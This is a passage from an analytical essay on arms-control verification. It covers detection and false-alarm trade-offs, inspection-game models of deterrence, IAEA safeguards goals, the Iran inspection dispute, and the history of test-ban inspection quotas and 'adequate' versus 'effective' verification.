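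Violators can also plan to defeat several systems at once. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) recommended having outside experts invent ways for the Soviets to cheat, much as Melman's evasion teams had done twenty years earlier. The experts would get about as much information on American intelligence methods as the Soviets probably had. This kind of exercise can uncover weaknesses that several sources share and that counting reports of no violations cannot reveal.

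More monitoring also produces more false alarms. With three independent reports, each with a 10 percent probability of a false alarm, a compliant country has about a 27 percent chance of triggering at least one. A government that monitors more often has to be ready to weigh alarms against the clean reports.

### Evidence comes in degrees

The reports discussed so far were either alarms or clean, but the underlying evidence is usually a matter of degree. The SALT II treaty, which the United States signed in 1979 but never ratified, allowed certain changes to long-range missiles only within narrow limits. Senator Gordon Humphrey, a critic of the treaty, objected in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980) that a new missile could be only 5 percent larger in volume, while American estimates of existing missiles' volumes were reportedly uncertain by about 10 percent.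 He asked how anyone could verify such a small change from such an uncertain baseline.

A simplified version of his problem shows how much such a measurement can change a government's belief about compliance. Suppose a compliant missile is 5 percent larger than the old one and a violating missile is 10 percent larger. Analysts' estimates follow a bell curve around the true figure, with about two-thirds falling within five percentage points of it. An estimate of 10 percent is then only about 1.6 times as likely to come from the violating missile as from the compliant one, so a government that had put the probability of a violation at 10 percent would raise it to about 15 percent. An estimate of 20 percent is 12 times as likely to come from the violating missile, and would raise the same initial probability to about 58 percent.

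Humphrey's objection is strong if the errors in measuring the old and new missiles are unrelated. But if analysts measure both by the same method and overestimate both by the same proportion, much of the error cancels when they compare the two, and they may estimate the change in volume more accurately than either volume.

In practice somebody has to decide how large an estimate must be before the government treats it as an alarm. In the simplified example, the choice has these effects:

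| Estimated growth that triggers an alarm | Detection probability | False-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 percent | 84 percent | 50 percent |
| More than 10 percent | 50 percent | 16 percent |
| More than 15 percent | 16 percent | 2 percent |

The instruments and analysts are the same in every row. A government that wants to catch more violations can lower the threshold, but it will then raise more false alarms.

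O'Neill recommends plotting this trade-off with the false-alarm probability on the horizontal axis and the detection probability on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point, and together the points form what he calls the identification curve. Engineers developed the same graph under the name "receiver operating characteristic," and researchers also use it to study medical tests and human perception. In arms control, seismologists had mainly been the ones using it, to tell nuclear explosions from earthquakes.

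The curve starts at the bottom left, where the government never raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where it always does. A worthless system's curve would be a straight diagonal line between these corners, since its alarms would be as likely under compliance as under cheating. A perfect system's curve would rise straight up the left side to 100 percent detection with no false alarms, then run along the top. If one system's curve is above and to the left of another's everywhere between the corners, the first system is better, whatever threshold the user prefers.

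The slope at any point on the curve equals the likelihood ratio of evidence that just reaches the threshold. In the missile example, the slope is about 1.6 at the 10 percent threshold. The curve flattens toward the right because a government that sets a lower threshold acts on weaker evidence.

Two officials who use the same monitoring system have the same curve, even if only one of them expects cheating, but they will want to operate at different points on it. An official who expects cheating, or who thinks a missed violation would be disastrous, will choose a point farther to the right and accept more false alarms. With the curve, officials can therefore debate the quality of the monitoring separately from Soviet intentions or the value of the treaty.

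When two systems' curves cross, the better system depends on the user. O'Neill's example is a seismic network that flags possible nuclear tests. Letting inspectors drill for radioactivity wherever the network raises an alarm makes false accusations very rare, but the inspectors still miss any explosion the network did not flag. He calls such a system "sluggish" and thinks it suits a government that is cautious about accusing, while a "hair-trigger" system suits one that is quick to accuse.

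Drawing a real curve is hard. Seismologists can use records of earthquakes and explosions, but the countries that set off those explosions were not trying to hide them, so the curve may make a secret test look easier to detect than it would be. Experts would have to estimate the probabilities for evidence that depends on human judgment, such as a defector's story. O'Neill thought it might be more realistic to use the curves to think clearly than to make decisions.

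### The 1979 confidence ratings

O'Neill brought the curve into the debate over treaties partly to correct "detection-talk," his term for the habit of speaking as though monitoring either detects a violation or does not. He thought this language hid gradations in the evidence and the possibility of false alarms, and had led even specialists to adopt poor measures of quality.

Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, described a system for rating monitoring confidence to the Senate during the SALT II hearings. American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in monitoring a provision if they had a 90 to 100 percent chance of detecting a violation. A chance of 10 to 50 percent counted as "low" and anything under 10 percent as "very low." Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, lists two more grades between high and low, called high-moderate and moderate. A chart from the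 Federation of American Scientists has divisions at 50, 75 and 90 percent, so moderate probably began at 50 percent and high-moderate at 75.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence used these grades to judge SALT II. It found that the United States could monitor most limits on weapon numbers with high or high-moderate confidence, as long as the Soviets did not change their practices. Limits on weapon characteristics were much harder to monitor, though the committee still rated most of them from high to moderate. It had only low confidence in monitoring some provisions and warned that new concealment could lower its confidence in others.

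The committee explained in a footnote that the grades described uncertainty in monitoring, not military importance, so a low grade might apply to a provision whose violation would hardly matter. Lowenthal instead describes the grades as levels of confidence in the "adequacy" of verification, which would also include a judgment about how much cheating a country could tolerate. The Carter administration, in a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project, took the committee's findings as confirmation that the treaty was adequately verifiable, although the grades alone could not establish that.

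O'Neill's main objection was that the ratings left out false alarms. An agency could earn a perfect score by declaring a violation every time, however weak the evidence. The ratings can also mislead in less extreme cases. Suppose two systems each have a 90 percent chance of detection, so both rate as high confidence, and the prior belief in cheating is 10 percent. An alarm raises that belief to about 91 percent if it comes from a system with a 1 percent false-alarm probability, but only to 25 percent if the other system's false-alarm probability is 30 percent.

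Brown's ratings still had some value. After a clean report, the estimated probability of cheating would be about 1.1 percent with the first system and 1.6 percent with the second, so the false-alarm probability makes little difference. Senators deciding whether to ratify SALT II were mostly worried that the Soviets might cheat undetected, so the chance of detection was the more useful number for them. The chance of detection became inadequate once officials began to make accusations.

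The Reagan administration wanted monitoring evidence that was easier to interpret. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, promised verification provisions that would minimize ambiguity. O'Neill replied that a better verification system can sometimes leave more ambiguity, which is greatest when a government thinks cheating and compliance are equally likely.

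In one of O'Neill's invented examples, a new system increases the detection probability from 30 to 76 percent and halves the false-alarm probability from 20 to 10 percent. The prior belief in cheating falls from 53 to 12 percent, because a country under better monitoring has less reason to cheat. After an alarm, the inspecting government puts the probability of cheating at 50 percent, compared with 63 percent under the old system, because the much lower prior outweighs the stronger evidence. After a clean report, it puts the probability at only 3 percent, compared with 50 percent before. The example shows that an ambiguous alarm is not necessarily a sign of bad monitoring, but O'Neill chose the numbers to demonstrate the possibility, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

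### Disputes over facts and disputes over words

In March 1987 the Reagan administration published a list of twelve Soviet violations or likely violations. The Arms Control Association, which generally supported the treaties, answered each charge. O'Neill compared the two documents to see what kind of uncertainty led the two sides to disagree.

He classified six of the disputes as mainly factual. They concerned whether new Soviet missile defenses were mobile, whether underground nuclear tests had exceeded the permitted size, whether the Soviets had dismantled certain bombers, whether they had supplied toxins for use in Cambodia, whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Afghanistan, and whether a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had come from a biological weapons facility. Two were mainly about what treaty language meant, and two combined both kinds of uncertainty. The remaining two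 fitted neither category. One concerned a radar at Krasnoyarsk that both American parties considered a violation, and the other depended on a secret understanding between Washington and Moscow.

New evidence can settle a factual dispute, sometimes long afterward. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A photograph or a soil sample helps less when both sides know what happened but disagree about whether the treaty allowed it.

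The argument over telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, shows why. SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry unless doing so "impedes verification." In his chapter *Technology and politics*, from the same SIPRI study, Krass calls this criterion poorly defined because it made encryption generally legal but illegal in some cases, with no clear way to tell which. The United States could easily detect with its antennas that the Soviets were encrypting their signals, which they had begun to do in the mid-1970s. According to Lowenthal, U.S. officials had denied by 1982 that this impeded verification, but in January 1984 President Reagan formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the provision.

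O'Neill counts this as a dispute about words, but it also involves a factual question. If analysts can't read an encrypted signal, they may not know whether it carried measurements they needed to check compliance with the treaty. A clearer rule, such as a list of measurements that each side had to transmit unencrypted, would have reduced the disagreement more than a better antenna.

His classification is one scholar's reading of two documents written to win an argument, and other scholars might classify a case or two differently. But he found a reasonably similar pattern in Soviet accusations against the United States. For example, the Soviet Union claimed that the United States had supplied nuclear materials to Israel, which was a question of fact. It also claimed that new American radars in Greenland and at Fylingdales in England went beyond the "modernization" that a treaty allowed, which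 was a question of meaning.

Better monitoring may even produce more accusations. O'Neill suggests that with better surveillance, a government that could once question only how many missiles its rival had might begin to question the missiles' details. This matters more if the government treats every provision as essential, as Reagan did. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, he repeated that his administration would accept nothing less than strict compliance with all provisions.

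Suppose a treaty has 20 provisions, and monitoring each one carries an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm every year. A country that complied with all of them would still set off at least one alarm in about 88 percent of years, and a rival that took every alarm as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse it in each of those years.

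## How the chance of detection deters cheating

A government thinking of cheating can estimate how likely its rival is to notice, and may comply because the risk is too high. Monitoring can therefore prevent violations as well as reveal them. Game theorists study this effect with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as models of an inspector who checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation it may want to break. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes them from quality control because a violator, unlike a faulty machine part, plans around the inspector. The first inspection games, in the 1960s, dealt with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing and environmental control.

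### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a government would gain G by cheating without detection and lose L if its rival detected the cheating, both compared with what it would have by complying. If the detection probability is d, cheating brings an average gain of

(1 − d)G − dL

Complying brings zero, so cheating is a losing bet when

d > G / (G + L)

If a government gains 10 (G) by cheating undetected and loses 30 (L) if caught, the detection probability has to exceed 25 percent to deter it. At exactly 25 percent, the government has three chances in four of gaining 10 and one chance in four of losing 30, so its expected gain is zero. If L is only 2, the detection probability has to exceed 83 percent, more than three times as high, although the gain from cheating is the same. Only the ratio of G to L matters, so a gain of 100 and a loss of 300 also give a threshold of 25 percent.

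The formula treats detection and punishment as a single event. If monitoring has a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, but the rival would act on only half of those it catches, the cheater faces a 20 percent chance of losing 30 and will cheat. Deterrence also depends on the cheater's own estimate of the risk, so a satellite that nobody knows about can't deter a violation, even though it may catch one.

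False alarms weaken deterrence because a country that complies may be punished anyway. If the false-alarm probability is 10 percent and a falsely accused country loses 30, the same as a cheater who is caught, then complying brings an average loss of 3. The detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 25 to 32.5 percent. A government that expected to be accused whatever it did would have no reason to comply.

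### Choosing sites at random

Inspectors can rarely visit every site. Suppose a country declares 50 sites, one of which hides a violation, and inspectors visit ten at random each year. If they always recognize the violation when they visit that site, they have a 20 percent chance of finding it in any one year. If they draw a new random sample each year and the violation stays where it is, the chance of missing it five years in a row is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. They therefore have about a 67 percent chance of finding it within five years.

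The time a violator needs determines whether the one-year or the five-year figure matters. If one year of cheating is enough to gain the full 10, inspections in later years come too late. Inspectors would then have to visit 13 of the 50 sites a year to exceed the 25 percent threshold, and 42 to exceed the 83 percent threshold.

If inspectors choose ten of the 50 sites at random each year, every site has a 20 percent chance of a visit that year, including the sites they have just seen. If they instead visited ten different sites each year until they had seen all 50, they would be certain to find any violation that stayed at one site within five years. But a violator that knew the schedule could start work at a site the day after the inspectors left and have almost five years before they came back.

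A violator is less likely to be caught if it concentrates its cheating at one site. If it spread the work over three of the 50 sites, ten random visits would have about a 50 percent chance of reaching at least one of the three. An undeclared fifty-first site would be safer still for the violator, because inspectors who choose only from the declared list would never visit it.

A cheater could also move the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, lists borrowing nuclear material from one facility to fill a gap at another during an inspection as a known method of concealment. Inspecting several sites at once makes this harder. *Inspection in Arms Control* (Ruckle 1992) calls this parallel inspection, as opposed to sequential inspection, such as a guard checking trucks one after another at a gate.

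### When to use a limited number of inspections

In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States demanded seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. According to O'Neill, this dispute led the game theorists Harold Kuhn, Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler to study how an inspector should use a limited quota of inspections. An inspector who investigates a suspicious tremor in March has one fewer inspection left to deter a test in October.

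In a hypothetical case, a country wants to cheat once, in one of two years, and its rival has one inspection, which will find any violation in the year it takes place. G is again 10 and L is 30. If the inspectors choose the year by tossing a coin and the country can't observe their choice, it faces a 50 percent chance of detection in either year. That is twice the threshold, so the country complies.

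But a host country knows when inspectors have come. If they come in the first year, it can cheat safely in the second. If they don't, it knows they will come in the second and complies. The inspectors do best to come in the first year with a probability of 20 percent. The country then gains an average of 2 whether it cheats at once (80 percent of 10, minus 20 percent of 30) or waits to see if the inspectors come in the first year (20 percent of 10), so it still has a small incentive to cheat. The same single inspection would deter the country if it couldn't tell when the inspection took place. Remote sensors therefore have an advantage over visits if the host can't tell when they are operating.

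Avenhaus and Krieger analyze a similar problem in which a violator gains more the longer it goes undetected. In one of their examples, a full inspection at the end of the year always reveals any violation, and inspectors can make one extra visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The violator chooses in advance when to start. If the inspectors always came at midyear, a violator could count on six months without detection by starting either in January or just after the visit. If they instead choose the quarter at random, picking the first with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/6, a violation goes undetected for at most five and a half months on average, whenever it starts.

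Randomizing therefore saves only half a month, but the extra visit greatly reduces the penalty needed for deterrence. If each undetected quarter is worth 10 to the violator, it could gain 40 without the visit by starting in January, so the penalty would have to exceed 40. With the randomly timed visit, a penalty of just over 18 is enough.

Avenhaus and Krieger also found that the inspectors' best schedule in this example doesn't depend on the size of the gain or the penalty. The odds of one third, one half and one sixth are best whether or not they deter the violator. Inspectors who can only guess at another country's motives can therefore still choose the best schedule, but they won't know whether it will deter cheating.

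Fewer, more thorough visits can be cheaper. In another example, inspectors check seals on nuclear material, at five minutes a seal, and must keep the average detection time to six months. With one extra visit a year, they have to check 84 of 100 seals. With two, they have to check 50 each time, for a total of 100, and with three, 46 each time, for a total of 138. One visit costs the least in labor and travel, unless 84 seals are too many to check in one working day.

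### Detection goals in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA applies this kind of reasoning routinely. In 2024 it applied safeguards, its term for monitoring nuclear material, in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In most of these states, it checks that no material has left peaceful use. In the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it monitors only selected facilities.

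The agency first decides how much missing material matters. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these figures:

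| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Either material in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

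The conversion times are cautious estimates. They assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the other parts of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

The agency uses these figures to set an inspection goal with two components. The quantity component requires inspectors to do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity, even a little at a time, between one full stocktaking and the next. The timeliness component requires them to return often enough to notice if a significant quantity disappears at once, so material that a state could convert quickly needs more frequent visits.

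The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Even with monthly checks, a state that diverted such uranium the day after a visit might finish converting it before the next one, unless a camera or a broken seal revealed the diversion.

The agency then sets a detection probability for each kind of violation it wants to find, such as the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period, and chooses the number and thoroughness of its inspections to reach it. One example in the glossary is a check of fresh reactor fuel with a 50 percent probability of detecting gross defects, meaning items from which most of the material is missing. By the threshold formula, a 50 percent chance deters a state only if the state would lose more through detection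 than it would gain by cheating. The overall risk to a state that wanted a weapon would usually be higher, because it would have to get past several checks.

The agency doesn't calculate a threshold for each state, and its glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable." Avenhaus and Krieger explain that choosing a target detection probability for a state is equivalent to assuming what that state would gain and lose. These gains and losses differ between states, so a single target for all of them will be higher than one state requires and too low for another. The American statistician Carl Bennett said that administrators who tried to set such a target were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem."

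The IAEA has partly moved away from uniform rules. The criteria it developed between 1988 and 1995 set the same inspection effort for the same kind of plant and material in every state. Since 2014 it has drawn up all its new plans state by state, considering the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation with inspectors and the routes by which it could acquire material for a weapon. The agency deliberately leaves out of its analysis of those routes whether the state intends to use them. This is understandable because it has to work with nearly every government, but it means that neither G nor L enters the plan.

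All these goals depend on access. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran refused even to discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Before the bombing, Iran had about 440 kilograms (972 pounds) of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. It would contain roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has also said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

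The monthly check was thus some 17 months behind. The agency had called it "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice" in an earlier report, quoted in Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* Satellite pictures showed vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched material, but not what they were doing there. The agency does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit for the first time on the day the bombing began. On 9 September 2026, diplomats said that the agency's board had reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Although Iran is known to have kept the inspectors out, nobody outside the country can verify whether it has moved the uranium.

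### Deciding whether to accuse

The inspecting government has to decide whether to accuse, and its decision depends on how likely it thinks cheating is. The threshold formula leaves this decision out and assumes the government punishes a fixed share of violations. O'Neill modeled the decision to accuse together with the other government's decision whether to cheat, and looked for an equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither government could do better by changing only its own.

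His example of a better monitoring system that makes alarms more ambiguous comes from this model. A cheater loses 1 if the inspecting government accuses it. Its gain from undetected cheating is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the cheater knows the figure. The inspecting government scores 1 if it makes no accusation and the other side has complied, −1 if it misses a violation, and 0 if it accuses, rightly or wrongly. A false accusation and a missed violation each lower its score by 1 compared with the right choice, so it accuses when it thinks the probability of a violation is above 50 percent.

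The old system detects 30 percent of violations and raises false alarms 20 percent of the time. If the inspecting government accused only after alarms, any country whose gain from cheating was above about 0.43 would cheat, and 57 percent of possible cases are above that level. Cheating would then be so common that it would be more likely than not even after a clean report. So the government accuses after every alarm and after 2.6 percent of clean reports. This raises a cheater's chance of being accused to about 32 percent, and the probability of cheating settles at 53 percent.

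The new system detects 76 percent of violations and raises false alarms 10 percent of the time. If the inspecting government accused after every alarm, nobody would cheat, because a 50 percent risk of accusation deters even a country with the maximum gain of 1. But then every alarm would be false, and the government would have no reason to accuse anyone. If it stopped accusing, cheating would resume. In equilibrium, it accuses after about 62 percent of alarms, which gives a cheater a 47 percent chance of being accused. Only countries with a gain above 0.88 still cheat, so the probability of cheating is 12 percent.

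This also explains why the government's belief in guilt after an alarm falls from 63 percent to exactly 50 percent. A government accuses after some alarms and not others only if it thinks the two choices are equally good, which here requires guilt and innocence to be equally likely. Under the old system, it accused after some clean reports and not others, so its belief in guilt was 50 percent after a clean report instead.

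O'Neill's probabilities imply the following outcomes, which don't add up to exactly 100 percent because of rounding:

| Outcome | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Complies, no accusation | 36 percent | 83 percent |
| Complies, falsely accused | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Cheats, accused | 17 percent | 5 percent |
| Cheats, no accusation | 36 percent | 6 percent |

Far fewer countries cheat under the new system, so the share of cases that end in a correct accusation falls from 17 to 5 percent. An official who judged the system by how many cheaters it exposed would therefore think it much worse than the old one.

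The inspecting government could do better still if it could commit in advance to how often it would accuse. Accusing after 66 percent of alarms instead of 62 would raise a cheater's risk to 50 percent and deter everyone. Maschler's papers from the 1960s show the advantage of announcing such a policy before seeing the evidence. O'Neill doubts that a government would follow through, because it would have to make accusations it believed were false, which might destroy a treaty it valued. He therefore leaves such commitments out of his model unless someone can identify a political mechanism that would enforce them.

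### When better monitoring leads to more cheating

In a second example, O'Neill shows that a better system can make cheating slightly more likely. The new system detects 46 percent of violations instead of 44 percent and cuts false alarms from 20 to 10 percent, yet the probability of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent.

O'Neill's explanation is that the new system encourages the government to be cautious. Given how the government uses each system, its chance of accusing an innocent country falls from 23.8 to 10.3 percent, while its chance of accusing a cheater falls only from 46.7 to 46.2 percent. The government gives up a little deterrence to make far fewer false accusations, so a few more countries find cheating worthwhile.

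O'Neill's results imply that the inspecting government considers a missed violation ten times as bad as a false accusation, so it is willing to accuse once the odds of cheating reach 1 to 10. Under the old system, a clean report multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.7 (56 percent divided by 80 percent), so starting odds of 1 to 7 (12.5 percent) fall to 1 to 10. Under the new system, a clean report multiplies the odds by 0.6, so they can start at 1 to 6 (14.3 percent) and fall to the same level. The government accuses after every alarm under both systems, but it also accuses after about 5 percent of clean reports under the old system and fewer than 1 percent under the new one, so a cheater that avoids an alarm is safer than before.

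This example shows that a government can't assume better instruments will reduce violations if it also becomes slower to accuse. Both governments prefer the new system, so the rise in cheating is not an argument against it. The rise is also less than two percentage points, and O'Neill designed the case to show that a rise could happen.

O'Neill reached a more general result. In O'Neill's model, whatever the payoffs and the quality of the monitoring, making cheating harder makes it less likely, and the inspecting government should demand stronger evidence before it accuses. This applies to a dispute from 1979, when an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Some commentators suspected a secret test by South Africa or Israel, and others replied that the sea there was too rough for anyone to choose it. In the model the skeptics are right,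 although one could argue that an unlikely place is a good one for a secret test because nobody would believe the evidence.

### Payoffs that nobody knows

O'Neill assumes that each government knows every number in the game except the cheater's exact gain, but real governments know far less. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in many applications inspectors can estimate the payoffs only very roughly or not at all. This is one reason most of their models minimize the time to detection and leave out deterrence.

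Ruckle found that analysts usually briefed officials on the probability of detecting violations, and officials then chose between proposals by intuition. They avoided estimating what a rival would gain by cheating because this required either guesswork or a great deal of analysis, and the estimate could change with the next political crisis. Opponents could also easily attack a position by criticizing the estimate behind it.

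He recommended testing a model over a range of payoffs instead of relying on one estimate. If analysts think a rival's gain is between 5 and 20 and its loss between 10 and 60, the threshold could be from 8 to 67 percent. A system with a 70 percent chance of detection would deter the rival in every case, and one with a 5 percent chance would deter it in none. At 30 percent, whether the system would deter the rival depends on figures the analysts don't have, and they should say so.

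The models also treat each government as one player with one set of aims. Ruckle describes five roles within each side: inspector, evader, diplomat, spy and counterspy, though a real official may play several of them. The inspector wants to show that the other side can't cheat excessively, and the evader wants to keep open the possibility of cheating, now or later. The diplomat wants many inspectors to stay a fairly long time at each site and be friendly. The spy wants to learn about more than the treaty covers, and the counterspy wants to restrict where foreigners go and what they measure. Because inspection rights are nearly always reciprocal, an inspector who asks for more of them has to overcome the evader and the counterspy in his own government as well as those on the other side.

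A treaty's detection probability is therefore partly the result of bargaining within each government, and nobody may have chosen it to meet a deterrence threshold. The chance that a country will cheat is also hard to derive from a single set of payoffs. A defense ministry might gain from a secret program while the foreign ministry would bear most of the loss if it were exposed, so the formula could give a different answer for each.

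Ruckle expected that when the stakes were high, an evader would never allow a clear detection. It would close its airports or report an epidemic just as inspectors were due to arrive. If they found something anyway, it would say they had made a mistake, fabricated the evidence, or misread the treaty. For years the Soviet Union denied that its radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, until its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it did.

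One solution is to treat a blocked inspection as equivalent to a violation. Ruckle points out that the main threat behind such a rule is to abandon the treaty, which would also hurt the side making the threat. If the violator doesn't believe that its rival would leave, it will put L close to zero, and the detection probability needed to deter it will approach 100 percent.

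## How much uncertainty governments accept and how they answer violations

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected a political judgment about how much residual uncertainty, the doubt that remains after all monitoring, the government should accept. War on the Rocks notes that neither number came from a technical expert.

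Nearly all the doubt concerned underground tests. Explosions in the air or under water produce sound waves that instruments can pick up from far away, and those in the air also release radioactive debris. An explosion deep enough underground releases no debris, so a distant observer can detect it only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes produce too. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how Western and Soviet experts meeting in Geneva in 1958 hoped to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas after an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. But seismologists can tell the direction of this first movement only if it stands out from the background vibration, and the waves from a small explosion may be too weak.

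The experts proposed 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90 percent of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Inspectors would have to visit the rest. Soviet estimates of the number of visits were as low as 20 a year, and American estimates were as high as 100. The experts had little data, since only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion had ever taken place. After more tests in Nevada that autumn, American officials decided that the system could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China might be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions.

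Decoupling, the technique for muffling explosions that Schelling mentioned in 1960, made the problem look worse. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity sends much weaker waves to distant stations, because the surrounding rock springs back instead of deforming permanently. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic, but even that would make a 20-kiloton explosion look like one of 2 kilotons. Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about an agreement would spend money finding ways around it.

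### The bargaining over inspections

In 1960 the United States wanted to inspect about 30 percent of unidentified events, or roughly 20 a year in the Soviet Union. According to TIME's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviets offered three inspections that August and withdrew the offer in November 1961. In December 1962, Nikita Khrushchev accepted inspections again, though the Arms Control Association says Moscow would permit at most two or three.

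Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American offer. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* explains that two conversations with the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had led the Soviets to think he would settle for two to four inspections a year. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, insisted he had never gone below eight to ten. He had started from one inspection for every five unidentified events, which meant 12 inspections a year if there were 60 such events, the most Soviet scientists had claimed, and up to 20 under the higher American estimates. He had then lowered his figure because detection was improving.

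Dean also said that a quota of two or three would really amount to one. The United States could never let itself run out, so after using the first it would always face a great debate about whether it could use the others.

How much four extra inspections would have helped depends on how many secret tests a cheater wanted to conduct. Suppose 60 events a year remain unidentified, one is a secret test, and inspectors choose among them at random. Three inspections would have a 5 percent chance of reaching the test, and seven about 12 percent. By the threshold formula, even 12 percent would deter only a government that stood to lose more than seven times what it hoped to gain. But a country developing new weapons would probably need many tests. If ten of the 60 events were secret tests, three inspections would have a 43 percent chance of reaching at least one, and seven a 74 percent chance. Inspectors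 could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but they would also have to find evidence once they arrived.

In February 1963, the United States reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, but it and the Soviet Union got no closer to agreement. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev said that he would permit no inspections at all, according to the State Department. President Kennedy had already told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to seek a more limited ban if a complete one proved impossible. On 25 July, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain initialed a treaty that still permitted underground tests. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, excluding underground tests from the ban removed the need for inspections.

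The more than 1,500 underground tests that countries carried out over the next three decades showed that the American estimates had been much too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales put the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that resemble a 5-kiloton explosion at approximately zero a year. One reason for the error is that American experts had assumed it would take about 20 kilotons to produce a seismic magnitude of 4.75. At what became the main Soviet test site, it took only about 2.5 kilotons. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, though nobody had built the network that the experts proposed.

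The two governments gave up a complete ban partly because of doubt about detecting underground explosions, and that doubt shrank considerably within a few years. The negotiators could not have foreseen this, because there had been so few underground tests to learn from. Better seismology would still have left some doubt about small or decoupled explosions.

### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

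American officials spent the next quarter of a century trying to define how much doubt they would accept. In 1969 President Nixon told his SALT negotiators that any limits had to be subject to adequate verification. In 1977 Congress amended the arms-control law to call "adequate verification of compliance" an "indispensable part" of any agreement (quoted in Shearer 1984, *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*). According to *The politics of verification*, a chapter in Krass's SIPRI study, the House had suggested "effective," but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

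The law did not define adequate verification. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, the test was whether American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that "would pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance," and do so "in time for the United States to respond effectively." The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed four considerations: how friendly or hostile the parties were, how much risk a violation would create, how easily the other side could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring.

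Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the Senate that this standard put the Soviets in a "double bind": cheating too small for the United States to notice would bring too little military benefit to be worth the political risk, and the United States would notice anything larger in time to act. When one senator objected to the word "adequately," Brown replied that whether the standard was acceptable would depend on the alternative.

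The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms-control director, set out two principles for the new standard. First, negotiators would begin with limits that mattered strategically, even if satellites could not monitor them, and then design whatever verification those limits required. Second, verification would have to detect real threats in time, as the old standard required, but also "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing."

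Krass considered the new word, "effective", little more than a way for Reagan to distance himself from earlier presidents. Later definitions partly support him. In 1988 Paul Nitze, defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the Senate, called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. This was close to the 1970s standard. But four years later, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger.

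Verification changed more in practice. The SALT agreements relied on national technical means, such as satellites, while the INF Treaty brought American inspectors to Soviet missile bases and a missile factory. Rostow's first principle made such inspections more important because it let negotiators go beyond what satellites could see.

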